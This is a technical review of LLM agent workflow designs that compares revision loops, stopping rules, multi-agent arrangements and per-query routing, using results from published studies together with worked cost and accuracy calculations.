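If a model starts at 70% accuracy, and each round of revision corrects 20% of its wrong answers (r) and makes 10% of its right answers wrong (d), revising every answer leaves it at 67% after five rounds. A loop that stops once the answer is correct takes it to 90%, although the model is no better at revising. Under the same stopping rule, a program that guesses at random on four-option questions, with up to five more independent guesses after the first, reaches 82%.

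With GPT-4o on the QALD-10 benchmark, INTERACSPARQL's F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missing and extra results) rose from 0.136 for a single attempt to 0.307 with a limit of one round, 0.393 with five and 0.417 with ten. The five-round figures are identical to the paper's main result, which suggests that the main result used the same stopping rule. Some of the improvement is probably still real, because the loop can run queries and look up the identifiers of people and properties. Without those tools it scored only 0.112, lower than a single attempt. But developers can't use these figures to decide how many rounds to allow, because they leave out the harm that later rounds would do to queries that were already right.

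A quick way to detect this problem in a paper is to check how many right answers became wrong after revision. If the paper reports that none did, either the evaluator is very reliable or the loop used the reference answers to decide when to stop.

### Writing and other matters of taste

The formula assumes that a draft is either right or wrong, but a product description can be better or worse in several ways, and readers may disagree about which version is better. The evaluator for such a task is usually a model, so a rising score shows that the drafts increasingly suit that model, though they may not suit readers.

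*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models tended to score their own answers higher than reference judgements did, though the bias was weaker in larger models. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) traced part of this bias to familiarity. Models rated low-perplexity text, which is easy for a language model to predict, higher than human judges did, whether or not the models had written it. Using a different model as the evaluator may therefore not remove the bias, because both models may favor the same predictable text.

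In a loop, such a bias can build up from round to round. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that self-refinement made text more fluent and easier to understand but did not improve its quality. If the shop's evaluator gives fluent text higher scores, each revision of the kettle description may be smoother but less informative.

Written criteria help only in part. In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) gave models descriptions of possible weaknesses and had them score and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. One task was to pick the sentences in a privacy policy that answer a user's question, and the two criteria were to cover everything relevant and to stay on topic. GPT-4.1 found 66% of the relevant sentences, up from 45%, but the share of its chosen sentences that were relevant fell from 68% to 53%, and its mistakes strayed further from the topic. Its accuracy in judging whether the policy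 answered the question at all also fell, from 70% to 63% on 100 questions. The abstract nevertheless describes the method as improving reasoning without reducing accuracy. The model seems to have added sentences more readily than it left them out, so it did better on the first criterion and worse on the second.

On another task, finding evidence about scientific claims, GPT-4.1 recovered more of the evidence with no change in accuracy. Revising to criteria can therefore work, but a developer has to measure the other qualities it might make worse.

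Tao and colleagues also tested a subjective task with a known answer, in which models read film reviews and guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that each reviewer had given. Reconsidering made the guesses worse for all five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average squared error rose from 1.59 to 2.06, while people's fell from 2.43 to 2.00. The models' second guesses appeared to move towards their usual ratings and away from the particular review. If revision has the same effect on prose, it will remove what was distinctive in the first draft.

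*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an occasionally wrong evaluator is acceptable for giving advice but dangerous when it makes the final decision over thousands of rounds, because revisions will eventually hit on its mistakes and build on them. The paper recommends giving more authority to mechanical checks, which are also by far the cheapest part of the loop to run. For the kettle, code should reject any revision that changes the capacity or drops the guarantee, however highly the judge rates it. To find out whether the loop improves the descriptions in other ways, the shop could show people the first and last drafts of fifty descriptions, in random order, and ask which they prefer.

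### When to stop

One more round is worth its cost if

value of a right answer × expected gain in accuracy > cost of the round

Only drafts that the evaluator rejects go through another round, so the gain depends on how many of those are wrong. In the earlier example, 70 out of 100 drafts are right and the evaluator rejects 15 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | 20% of right drafts rejected | 4% of right drafts rejected |
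|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 15 | 15 |
| Right drafts rejected | 14 | 2.8 |
| Repaired (40% of the wrong ones) | 6 | 6 |
| Spoiled (half of the right ones) | 7 | 1.4 |
| Net gain | −1 | +4.6 |

In the left column, the loop should not revise at all, however much a right answer is worth. In the right column, it makes 17.8 revisions and gains 4.6 right answers. At the earlier prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a revision and the evaluation that follows it together cost 1 cent, so continuing after a rejection costs about 3.9 cents per additional right answer. A developer deciding whether to build the loop must also count the first evaluation of all 100 drafts, which costs 38 cents and raises the cost per additional right answer to about 12 cents.

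The calculation needs separate rates for each round. If ATLAS revises only programs that have failed its tests, its first round needs about two revisions to produce each additional working program, its fifth needs about six and its seventh needs 26. A developer can estimate these figures by running the loop with a high limit on rounds on a few hundred labelled examples and recording whether each draft is correct. In SEPAL's data, the best limit would differ between test sets because later rounds helped on BoolQ and hurt on BBH.

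Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, extend this reasoning to outputs with a score. Their test case is code that must pass its tests and use little time and memory. At each round, the loop chooses the better of two options:

value now = max(worth of the current score, expected value after another round − cost of the round)

The second option includes the possibility of further rounds, so the rule can allow a round that isn't worthwhile by itself but leads to one that is. This complication mattered less in their measurements, because the loop keeps the best program so far and the expected gain shrinks as the score rises. Then, once the next round isn't worth running, no later round will be either, so the rule reduces to stopping when the score passes a threshold.

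A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about 1 cent in March 2026. If a perfect score of 1 is worth $1, the loop should stop when the expected gain from the next round falls below 0.01. If a perfect score is worth 10 cents, the threshold rises to 0.1. Most of the improvement across 50 tasks came in the first three or four rounds. Hammar and colleagues report that their rules were significantly more cost-efficient than earlier ones. The method depends on a trustworthy score because it keeps the highest-scoring draft, which may not be the best one if the judge is biased.

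Without a good score, the loop can at least detect a lack of progress. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures how much the meaning changes from one draft to the next, instead of relying only on a fixed number of rounds. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated rewriting changes a text quickly at first and then hardly at all, and suggests stopping after several small changes in a row. These rules save tokens, but a draft that has stopped changing is not necessarily good. For agents that take many steps, *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) calls the critic only when the next step looks ambiguous.

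An exact repeat of a failed draft is a stronger signal. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, produced the same complete text more than once. Among exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those with more repeats were much less likely to succeed later. Clearing the earlier conversation helped Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B write something new, but they then met the target in only 22% and 8% of those cases. After a repeat, code should stop asking the same model and send the task to a stronger one or to a person.

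## Which patterns won on which tasks in controlled comparisons

Most of the experiments so far tested one pattern against a simpler one, with different models and tasks each time. Three larger studies compared several patterns on the same tasks with the same models and tools. In these studies, a workflow counts as "multi-agent" if several model instances have separate roles or conversations, so the term covers parallel workers, debates and some evaluation loops.

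*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes matched-budget comparisons from natural-execution comparisons. In a natural-execution comparison, each workflow runs as designed, and researchers judge whether its accuracy justifies the tokens and calls it used. The first of the three studies is closer to natural execution because its workflows shared step limits but not token budgets.

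### Six workflows against one agent

Fu and colleagues rebuilt six published multi-agent workflows in one software framework and compared them with a single agent. All of them used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without built-in reasoning, and each ran three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. The table gives overall accuracy, token use relative to the single agent, and each workflow's largest gain and loss in percentage points.

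| Workflow | How it works | Accuracy | Tokens | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent with tools | 76.65% | 1.00 | – | – |
| EvoAgent | Combines answers from agents with different generated prompts | 79.70% | 1.27 | BBH, +16.3 | AIME, −12.2 |
| ChatEval | Three "experts" speak in turn for two rounds | 74.94% | 4.34 | IFEval, +22.3 | AIME, −44.5 |
| LLM-Debate | Two agents exchange answers for three rounds | 74.69% | 1.39 | HumanEval, +9.7 | AIME, −21.1 |
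| Jarvis | Orchestrator-workers | 69.32% | 0.36 | MBPP, +6.6 | BBH, −25.3 |
| CAMEL | One role instructs and gives feedback, the other does the work | 68.59% | 0.33 | MBPP, +6.0 | MMLU-Pro, −25.8 |
| AutoGen | A drafting agent alternates with a critic | 67.89% | 0.49 | MBPP, +5.3 | AIME, −31.1 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, by about three points in each of the three runs. Each additional correct answer took about 207,000 tokens, which would cost at least 41 cents at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price. EvoAgent starts over on every question and picks at random which prompts to recombine, so it is more like a vote among differently worded prompts than like evolution.

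Nearly two-thirds of its net gain came from BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems. Its lead on the other nine benchmarks combined was 1.2 points. The token figure may also be based on incomplete records, because EvoAgent creates 16 candidate agents per question, yet its recorded token use was lower than the single agent's on four of the ten benchmarks.

All six workflows beat the single agent on MBPP and lost to it on AIME, the competition mathematics test. AIME has only 30 problems, and EvoAgent lost by fewer than four, which could be due to chance. ChatEval's loss is harder to attribute to chance, because it solved one or two problems per run while the single agent solved 14 or 15.

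MBPP and HumanEval both consist of short Python programming problems, but AutoGen gained five points on one and lost 24 on the other. "Coding" is therefore too broad a category for choosing a pattern.

ChatEval's best result came on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys every explicit instruction in a prompt, such as a word limit. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 85.3%. ChatEval used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent overall but 13.7 times as many on IFEval, or about 920,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. Ordinary code can check most instructions of this kind, so it makes sense to first try checking the output with code and retrying when it fails.

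### Correct answers that never reached the output

ChatEval's loss on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, shows how a discussion can make answers worse. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the final output on 371 of the problems from one run.

| First expert's answer | Final output right | Final output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (350) | 314 | 36 |
| Wrong (21) | 6 | 15 |

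The repair rate was 29% and the damage rate was 10%. By the formula for evaluation loops, a process with these rates raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below 74%. The first expert was already right 94% of the time, and the discussion and extraction steps lowered accuracy to 86%. On this benchmark, ChatEval used 13 times as many tokens as the single agent.

In one case the error came after the discussion. The problem listed 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges, and someone ate two pieces of the fruit. The first and last recorded expert answers were both 12, but the final output was 10. This kind of failure would be much easier to fix than a bad argument between the experts, but developers who log only the final output cannot tell the two apart.

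### A different ranking on GAIA

The ranking changed on GAIA, whose 165 tasks require searching the web and reading files. Jarvis, fourth among the six workflows on the ten benchmarks, came first with 46.7%. It used 28% fewer tokens than the single agent, which scored 37.6%. EvoAgent scored 36.4% and used 3.4 times as many tokens as the single agent.

When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9% and beat all six workflows, while Jarvis fell to 26.1%. Each figure comes from one run, so differences of two or three points mean little, but Jarvis solved 15 more tasks than the single agent with GPT-4.1 and eight fewer with Qwen.

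Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the workflow. The same single agent solved 65% of the tasks with GLM-5, a newer open-weight model, but used about 836,000 tokens per task, compared with 460,000 with GPT-4.1.

The surrounding software may matter as much as the workflow pattern. A team of agents in Claude Code, running on GPT-4.1, solved 67% of the tasks using only 53,000 tokens per task. Its tools and limits differed from those of the other systems, and Fu and colleagues don't attribute the result to any one feature.

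### Five arrangements on six agentic tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that question-and-answer benchmarks are a poor guide to tasks in which an agent must act, observe the result and adapt. They tested a single agent and four multi-agent arrangements on six such tasks, using nine models on four of the tasks and eight on the other two, or 260 configurations in all. The newest models in the main experiment were from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation.

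In the independent arrangement, three agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The centralised arrangement uses the orchestrator-workers pattern for up to five rounds. In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debate. The hybrid arrangement adds exchanges between workers to the centralised arrangement.

| Task | Single agent | Best multi-agent result | Worst multi-agent result |
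|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
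| Crafting plans in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

The headline figures, which range from +80.8% on financial analysis to −70.0% on planning, are relative changes. The gain on financial analysis was 28 percentage points, and the loss on planning was 40.

The two extremes differ in how easily the work can be divided among agents. For a question about a company merger, one worker could read regulatory news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. A single agent looked into these one after another and covered less material.

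In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone to the grid and craft. The centralised version assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents spent effort on extra messages that gave them no new information.

Kim and colleagues describe the configurations as matched on compute, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but other figures in the paper don't fit this. The single agent could take up to 10 steps, while the three centralised workers could take up to 45 in total. The centralised arrangement was also about as successful as the single agent overall but had a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. If the multi-agent arrangements did have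 more compute, their losses on planning are more convincing, but their gains on financial analysis are less convincing because a single agent with the same compute might have closed some of the gap.

### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. In that equation, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

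0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when B is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, and negative above that. A strong single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while coordination costs just as much.

The exact threshold is uncertain. A value of 0.17 is slightly above the average, and the average single-agent success rate was 46.6%, so 45% looks a little low. The first coefficient, 0.040, is also not significantly different from zero. When Kim and colleagues accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the second coefficient's p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, so it was no longer significant.

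They still call the effect their most robust finding, mainly because the single agent's score remained a significant predictor by itself. But that term mostly reflects the fact that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. A related interaction did remain significant, and it suggests that the arrangements with the worst error propagation look worse when the baseline is strong.

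On SWE-bench Verified, the centralised arrangement raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Each score is based on 20 tasks and has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

The paper reports that the threshold correctly separated gains from losses in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give that figure if the single agent's score is compared with the best of the four multi-agent scores. Picking the best of four noisy scores makes gains look more common, especially where the single agent happened to do badly. With the average of the four instead, the threshold is correct in 13 of the 16 cases.

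A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that adding agents will help. On both BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, the single agent solved only about a third of the tasks, and multi-agent arrangements barely improved on that.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent arrangement and 4.4-fold in the centralised one. These figures are estimates, based on token counts in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so 17.2-fold does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

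The effect on final results was much smaller. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent failure rate of 53.4%. With an orchestrator, the failure rate was 53.7%, practically the same as for a single agent. In the regression, error amplification by itself did not predict success.

The independent arrangement is also a poor stand-in for voting. It joins three outputs without counting or comparing them, so one agent's mistake can end up in the result. In a majority vote, two correct agents would outvote the mistaken one.

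### Good choices from poor predictions

The regression explained only 37% of the variation in success rates on held-out results (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), but the arrangement it ranked first was the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random choice. Its predictions can be inaccurate and still identify the best arrangement, as long as that arrangement has the highest predicted rate. For example, if the regression predicts 50% for a single agent and 40% for a debate, and the true rates are 30% and 20%, both predictions are 20 points too high but the single agent is still correctly ranked first.

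The 87% also applies only to kinds of task already in the data, because the held-out cases came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. Each benchmark has a different number of tools, and the tool count is one of the equation's inputs, so it can in effect identify the benchmark, and the equation can predict whatever usually works there.

The equation did worse with newer models. Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, and it selected the hybrid arrangement for all three, though the hybrid was never the best. With GPT-5.2, following the equation would have lowered accuracy from 45% with a single agent to 39%. With the two Gemini models, the hybrid still beat a single agent, by six and eight points. A developer with a new task is better off testing two or three arrangements on a sample of it than relying on the equation.

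Evidence conflicts on whether the orchestrator or the workers should get the stronger model. In tests that mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, teams with strong workers beat teams with a strong orchestrator. A weaker Claude model directing Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers scored 42%, while the reverse scored 37%. But in the earlier experiment with small models on GAIA, reasoning mattered more in the orchestrator. It is safest to assume that neither role can reliably be given the cheaper model.

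### Mining 28,568 workflows

Both of these studies tested a few designs chosen by people. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead used AFlow, an automatic workflow designer, to generate the designs. They kept the failed and intermediate designs that such a program normally discards, which left 28,568 working workflows. The tasks were 26 kinds of logic puzzle, such as Sudoku, whose answers code can check. The workflows ran on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, with no tools and at most 20 calls per puzzle.

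AFlow built its workflows from six blocks. The table shows average results for workflows that consisted of one block.

| Block | Average score | Cost of 20 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of calls to one agent | 9% | $0.05 |
| Isolated solvers, then a call that combines their answers | 15% | $0.07 |
| Isolated solvers with a coordinator after each round | 15% | $0.21 |
| Debate | 17% | $0.09 |
| Debate with a moderator | 19% | $0.12 |
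| Agents who take turns adding to a shared document | 25% | $0.20 |

The shared document scored 10 points higher than the coordinated solvers at about the same cost, so spending alone doesn't explain its lead. Cadet and colleagues suggest that a written record loses less information than a conversation. For example, a worker on a Sudoku could read which cells earlier workers had ruled out instead of starting again. The document becomes more expensive to reread as it grows with each contribution. Each additional correct answer compared with debate cost about 7 cents.

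These averages mix different puzzles, so Cadet and colleagues also compared workflows within each kind of puzzle. They did this only for 13 of the 26, where features of a workflow predicted its score reasonably well. They then repeated the comparisons on searches they had held back. The median differences in those searches were:

- Workflows that **began with isolated solvers** scored 4.5 points lower than those that began another way.
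- Workflows with a **shared document** scored 13.5 points higher than those without one. This is a comparison with every other design, not with debate alone.
- Workflows whose **prompts were longer than the median** scored 11.8 points higher.

The first result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that agents working without any communication do badly. The penalty was small, though, and clearly distinguishable from chance on only four of 12 puzzles. Here too, a model combined the solvers' answers, so the result provides little evidence about a majority vote counted by code.

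The third result is that prompt detail made about as much difference as the choice of structure. This is perhaps the most useful result, because a developer can improve a prompt without adding calls. The number of slots that insert the original puzzle or earlier outputs into a prompt also made a difference, of 5.9 points. This fits the earlier evidence from prompt chains, where later steps failed because they hadn't received the original problem. Cadet and colleagues do not claim that length itself raises accuracy, and padding a prompt probably wouldn't help.

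None of these comparisons is a randomised experiment. AFlow edits workflows that have already scored well, so later designs tend to be better in several ways at once. A feature that becomes common late in a search can therefore look helpful without causing the improvement. The round number was left out of the data used to find promising features, but that does not remove the correlation.

### Small models in workflows against one call to GPT-5.4

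On some puzzles, workflows built from the small models beat a single call to the full GPT-5.4. On a navigation puzzle written in plain language, GPT-5.4 scored 10% and the workflows reportedly averaged 89%. On magic squares, the figures were 3% and 36%.

The comparison gave the two sides unequal budgets. GPT-5.4 made one call per puzzle, while the workflows could make up to 20, and the paper does not report the cost of the single calls. A fairer baseline would use the same budget to run GPT-5.4 with voting across several calls or with longer reasoning. Even low reasoning effort greatly improved GPT-5.4's accuracy in the relational reasoning test described earlier.

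The workflow averages are also doubtful. In a separate table covering every workflow, the average is 56% on the navigation puzzle, not 89%, and 13% on magic squares, not 36%. One call to GPT-5.4 beat these lower averages on 17 of the 26 puzzles, including Sudoku (58% against 30%). The averages include many poor designs that no developer would keep, but comparing against the best workflow is equally unfair, because Cadet and colleagues picked it from about a thousand after seeing the scores.

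On the navigation puzzle, GPT-5.4 unexpectedly scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini, which got 15%, so something other than ability, perhaps the required answer format, may have lowered the single-call scores. The workflows' lead on that puzzle shows that a search can find a much better procedure than a bare prompt, but not that several calls to small models are better value than one call to a large model with a good prompt.

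### Comparisons on newer models

Few controlled comparisons use the models of late 2026. The closest is *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), in which Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 translated scientific code in 14 runs. A loop cost less overall than a multi-agent workflow, in which each parallel agent received its own copy of the background material. Reading costs therefore grew with the number of files attempted, while the number finished depended on a single integration step. However, the stopping rules differed. A loop could end when it used up a fixed budget for writing and review or when an agent reported that it had finished, but the multi-agent workflow ended only at an approval gate.

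The clearest recent win for a multi-agent workflow comes from *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), which tested three models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, on turning factory scheduling problems into working programs. A direct call succeeded 14.8% of the time, a single agent 33.3% and a multi-agent workflow 59.3%. All three were much better at formulating the problem than at implementing it, and nearly all of the workflow's advantage over the single agent came from fewer implementation errors. For the two models with reported token counts, the workflow used about 1.6 times as many tokens as the single agent, so this comparison did not hold token use equal either.

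A workflow can lose to a single agent at equal compute, even on material that looks divisible. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about long documents. The single agent scored 48.0% against the workflow's 40.5% on one benchmark, and 38.0% against 33.0% on another that uses financial documents. The paper also reports a gain of 39.28 for the workflow on a dataset that its own method had made harder. This result supports its argument that workflows help on tasks a single agent can't solve, but a test built to require a workflow gives little evidence of how common such tasks are.

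Newer evidence mostly supports the earlier finding that most of debate's benefit comes from the vote. *PACE* (2026) summarises an experiment by Ferreira and colleagues with 23 models from 11 vendor families, in which debate often tied with or trailed a majority vote when both generated the same amount of text. It also cites an experiment in which voting matched or beat debate in 93% of comparable settings.

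A multi-agent workflow doesn't always cost more than a single agent. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used roughly four times as many input tokens as the multi-agent workflow, because every request included the instructions for every role. With o4-mini, the single agent scored 0.932 and the multi-agent workflow 0.904. With GPT-4.1, the single agent scored 0.655 and the multi-agent workflow 0.661, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Loading instructions into the single agent's prompt only when they are needed might achieve the same saving.

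Reasoning models also make it harder to match budgets. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) sets each team's budget from what a single agent used on the same customer-service tasks. Reasoning made up 82% of the Gemini agents' output, so a budget that counted only visible text would have missed most of it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) instead matches the number of calls on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counts every call in a parallel batch. However, one system's calls can still be much longer than another's.

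### Task features and the patterns that suited them

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Older" means that the evidence comes mainly from models released in 2025 or before.

| Task feature | Result | Agreement or conflict | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines of research | Orchestrator-workers gained 28 points on financial analysis | **Conflict:** Gao and colleagues also found gains on long documents, but *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* found losses at equal compute | Mixed |
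| Each step depends on the last | The single agent won by 22 to 40 points on planning | **Agreement:** Tran and Kiela found the same on multi-step questions, except at very small budgets | Older |
| Web research | Jarvis gained 9 points on GAIA with GPT-4.1 and lost 5 with Qwen3-32B; debate gained 3 on BrowseComp-Plus | **Conflict** between models | Older |
| Competition mathematics | All six workflows lost on AIME | **One study**, with no plain vote among the six | Older |
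| Short programs | All six gained on MBPP; on HumanEval, debate gained 10 points and AutoGen lost 24 | **Conflict** between similar benchmarks | Older |
| Repairing or translating large programs | The single agent was slightly ahead on repairs; a loop was cheaper for translation | **Partial agreement:** weak models gained from a team on repairs | Older for repairs, 2026 for translation |
| Turning a problem into a formal program | A multi-agent workflow gained 26 points over a single agent | **One study**, with unequal budgets | Mixed |
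| Explicit formatting instructions | ChatEval gained 22 points, debate lost 10 and Jarvis lost 20 | **Conflict** within one study | Older |
| Logic puzzles without tools | A shared document beat debate and isolated solvers | **One study**, though Kim and colleagues also found that isolated agents did badly | Small 2026 models |
| Office work with many tools | Small differences, from −7 points to +4 | **One study** | Older |

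The result in the row on dependent steps is the most likely to hold for newer models, because two workers cannot usefully run in parallel if one needs the other's result, however capable the model is. The results in the rows on mathematics and formatting are the least likely to hold. They come from GPT-4.1, and current models reason by default and follow exact constraints much better, so both the single agent's score and the room for improvement will have changed.

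## Choosing a pattern separately for each query

No workflow in those comparisons performed best on every task, and a single task can contain both easy and hard queries. A customer's question about opening hours needs only a direct answer, but a question about a return deadline may need chain-of-thought or voting. A developer who uses the same pattern for both will either spend more than necessary on the first or risk a wrong answer to the second.

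Routing chooses a pattern from the query alone, before the model attempts an answer. Escalation starts with a pattern that uses little compute and moves to one that uses more if the answer fails a check. A learned policy is a small model trained on records of how different patterns performed on past queries, and it can set the tools, prompts and token limits along with the pattern. All three make a new decision for each query. A developer can instead search once for a workflow that does well on the whole task and use it for every query.

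*When to Reason* (2025) describes two early systems that chose a model for each query rather than a pattern. FrugalGPT learned which models to call for which queries and cut costs by up to 98%. RouteLLM used human preferences to learn when a query needs the stronger of two models.

### What a router has to beat

Suppose that 60% of queries are easy, and direct answering and voting both get 95% of these right. On the hard queries, direct answering gets 40% right and voting gets 70%. Direct answering uses 1 unit of compute per query and voting uses 5.

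| Method | Accuracy | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| Always vote | 85.0% | 5.00 |
| Perfect router | 85.0% | 2.60 |
| Router that misjudges 20% of each kind | 82.6% | 2.76 |
| Random choice at the same cost | 78.3% | 2.76 |

The imperfect router sends a fifth of the easy queries to a vote, which wastes money, and a fifth of the hard ones to a direct answer, which lowers accuracy. It still keeps most of the benefit. In the last row, a random 44% of queries go to the vote. A router is useful only if it beats this random split, which can be made without assessing the queries.

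If running the router adds 0.5 units per query, the total rises to 3.26. Random choice with the same total would get 79.8% right, so the router's lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.8. If the router is a call to the same model, it may use as many units as a direct answer, which would reduce the lead to 1.3 points. The lead disappears if the router uses 1.44 units.

Whether to use the router also depends on the value of a correct answer. With a router that costs 0.5 units, routing is the best of the three realistic options only if a correct answer is worth between about 24 and 72 units. Below that range, it is best to answer every query directly, and above it, to use voting for every query.

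### Checking the cheap answer first

Escalation can do better than routing on the same queries. Suppose the vote is right whenever the direct answer is. Direct answering gets 27% of all queries wrong, and a perfect check would send only those to the vote. This would give 85% accuracy and use 2.35 units, fewer than the perfect router uses, because the router runs a vote on every hard query, including the 40% that a direct answer would have got right.

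If the check catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, the system reaches 82.6% accuracy and uses 2.45 units. This matches the imperfect router's accuracy with 0.31 fewer units. The 2.45 units don't include running the check, which takes close to zero units for a set of tests but not for a judging model. Users also wait longer for escalated queries, because the vote starts only after the direct answer fails the check.

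*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) recommends routing for tasks where code can estimate quality accurately before the model answers, and escalation (cascading) for tasks where it can do so afterwards. Programming tasks with tests clearly suit escalation. Where no test exists, agreement among a few samples can serve as a rough check.

The paper also combines the two in a method called cascade routing. It chooses from all the options again at each step, rather than moving through them in a fixed order as ordinary escalation does, so a query that looks very hard after the first attempt can go straight to the most expensive option.

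### Predicting which pattern will succeed

A router needs an estimate of how likely each pattern is to succeed on a query. Huang and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate this for voting, beam search and best-of-n selection. They ran each method repeatedly on a set of mathematics problems and recorded how often it was right. The network's inputs were an embedding of the problem (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), the problem's length, and the method's settings, such as the number of samples. They estimated each method's cost as its average on the training problems. This worked almost as well as using the true costs, which suggests that cost depended much more on the method than on the problem.

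For each new problem, the router chooses the method with the highest predicted accuracy minus penalties for tokens and latency. With low penalties it often chose beam search, and as the penalties rose it moved to lighter methods and fewer samples. It consistently balanced accuracy against token use and latency better than any fixed method, but the test covered only mathematics and one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

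The same approach can choose a group of models whose answers the code then combines. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) scores each possible group with

α × estimated chance of a right answer + (1 − α) × (1 − cost)

where cost runs from 0 to 1 and α sets the importance of accuracy. Five models already give 31 possible groups, and ten give 1,023, so estimating the chance for every group becomes difficult.

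Some published results make routers look better than they would be in use. *When Should LLMs Reason?* chooses between direct answering and reasoning, either once for a whole dataset after probing 50 queries or separately for each query. The per-query evaluation correctly includes the tokens used for probing. But whenever the router chooses a mode other than direct answering, the evaluation counts the query as correct if either that mode or a direct answer gets it right. A deployed system would have to choose one answer without knowing which is right. If successes were independent, this scoring rule would give 82% accuracy on the hard queries in the example, where the vote alone gets 70%.

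### Searching for one workflow with AFlow

AFlow, the program behind many of the workflows in earlier sections, makes its choice once per task. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, represent each workflow as code and search for a good one as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of the labelled queries for validation. Run a blank workflow on them five times and keep the queries whose scores vary most.
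2. Pick one of the best workflows so far, or the blank one. The choice favours high scores but is partly random, so that the search does not get stuck.
3. Have a model edit the workflow's code or prompts, using a record of which earlier edits helped and which did not.
4. Run the new workflow on the validation queries several times, record its score, and return to step 2.

Each new workflow is a modified version of an earlier one, so the workflows form a tree. The model can build them from ready-made blocks such as voting, reviewing and revising, and testing code.

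Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.7% over workflows designed by people. On some tasks, the search also let smaller models beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of its running cost. But the search itself can cost much more than a few queries. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one workflow, using the recommended settings with at most 20 rounds.

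### How ARC configures a workflow

Taparia and colleagues argue that the best configuration varies too much between queries for any single workflow to suit them all. Their system, ARC, chooses one of the nine patterns listed at the start for each query, along with tools, token budgets and prompts. It bases the choice on an embedding of the query and a few simple features: the query's length, how many numbers it contains, and whether it seems to need several steps or a tool.

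The menu is large. Each of two agents in a workflow can have any combination of four tools, which gives 16 possibilities per agent, and each of three agents has one of three token budgets. Multiplying these by the nine patterns gives

9 × 16² × 3³ = 62,208

configurations. ARC rules out those that make no sense, such as a second agent's tools in a one-call pattern, which leaves 41,904. After one small network chooses the configuration, another builds the prompts from short ready-made instructions, such as "Verify intermediate steps", until it chooses to stop. The language model itself does not change.

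Training works by trial and error. ARC tries a configuration on a training query, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. With the published weights, the reward is

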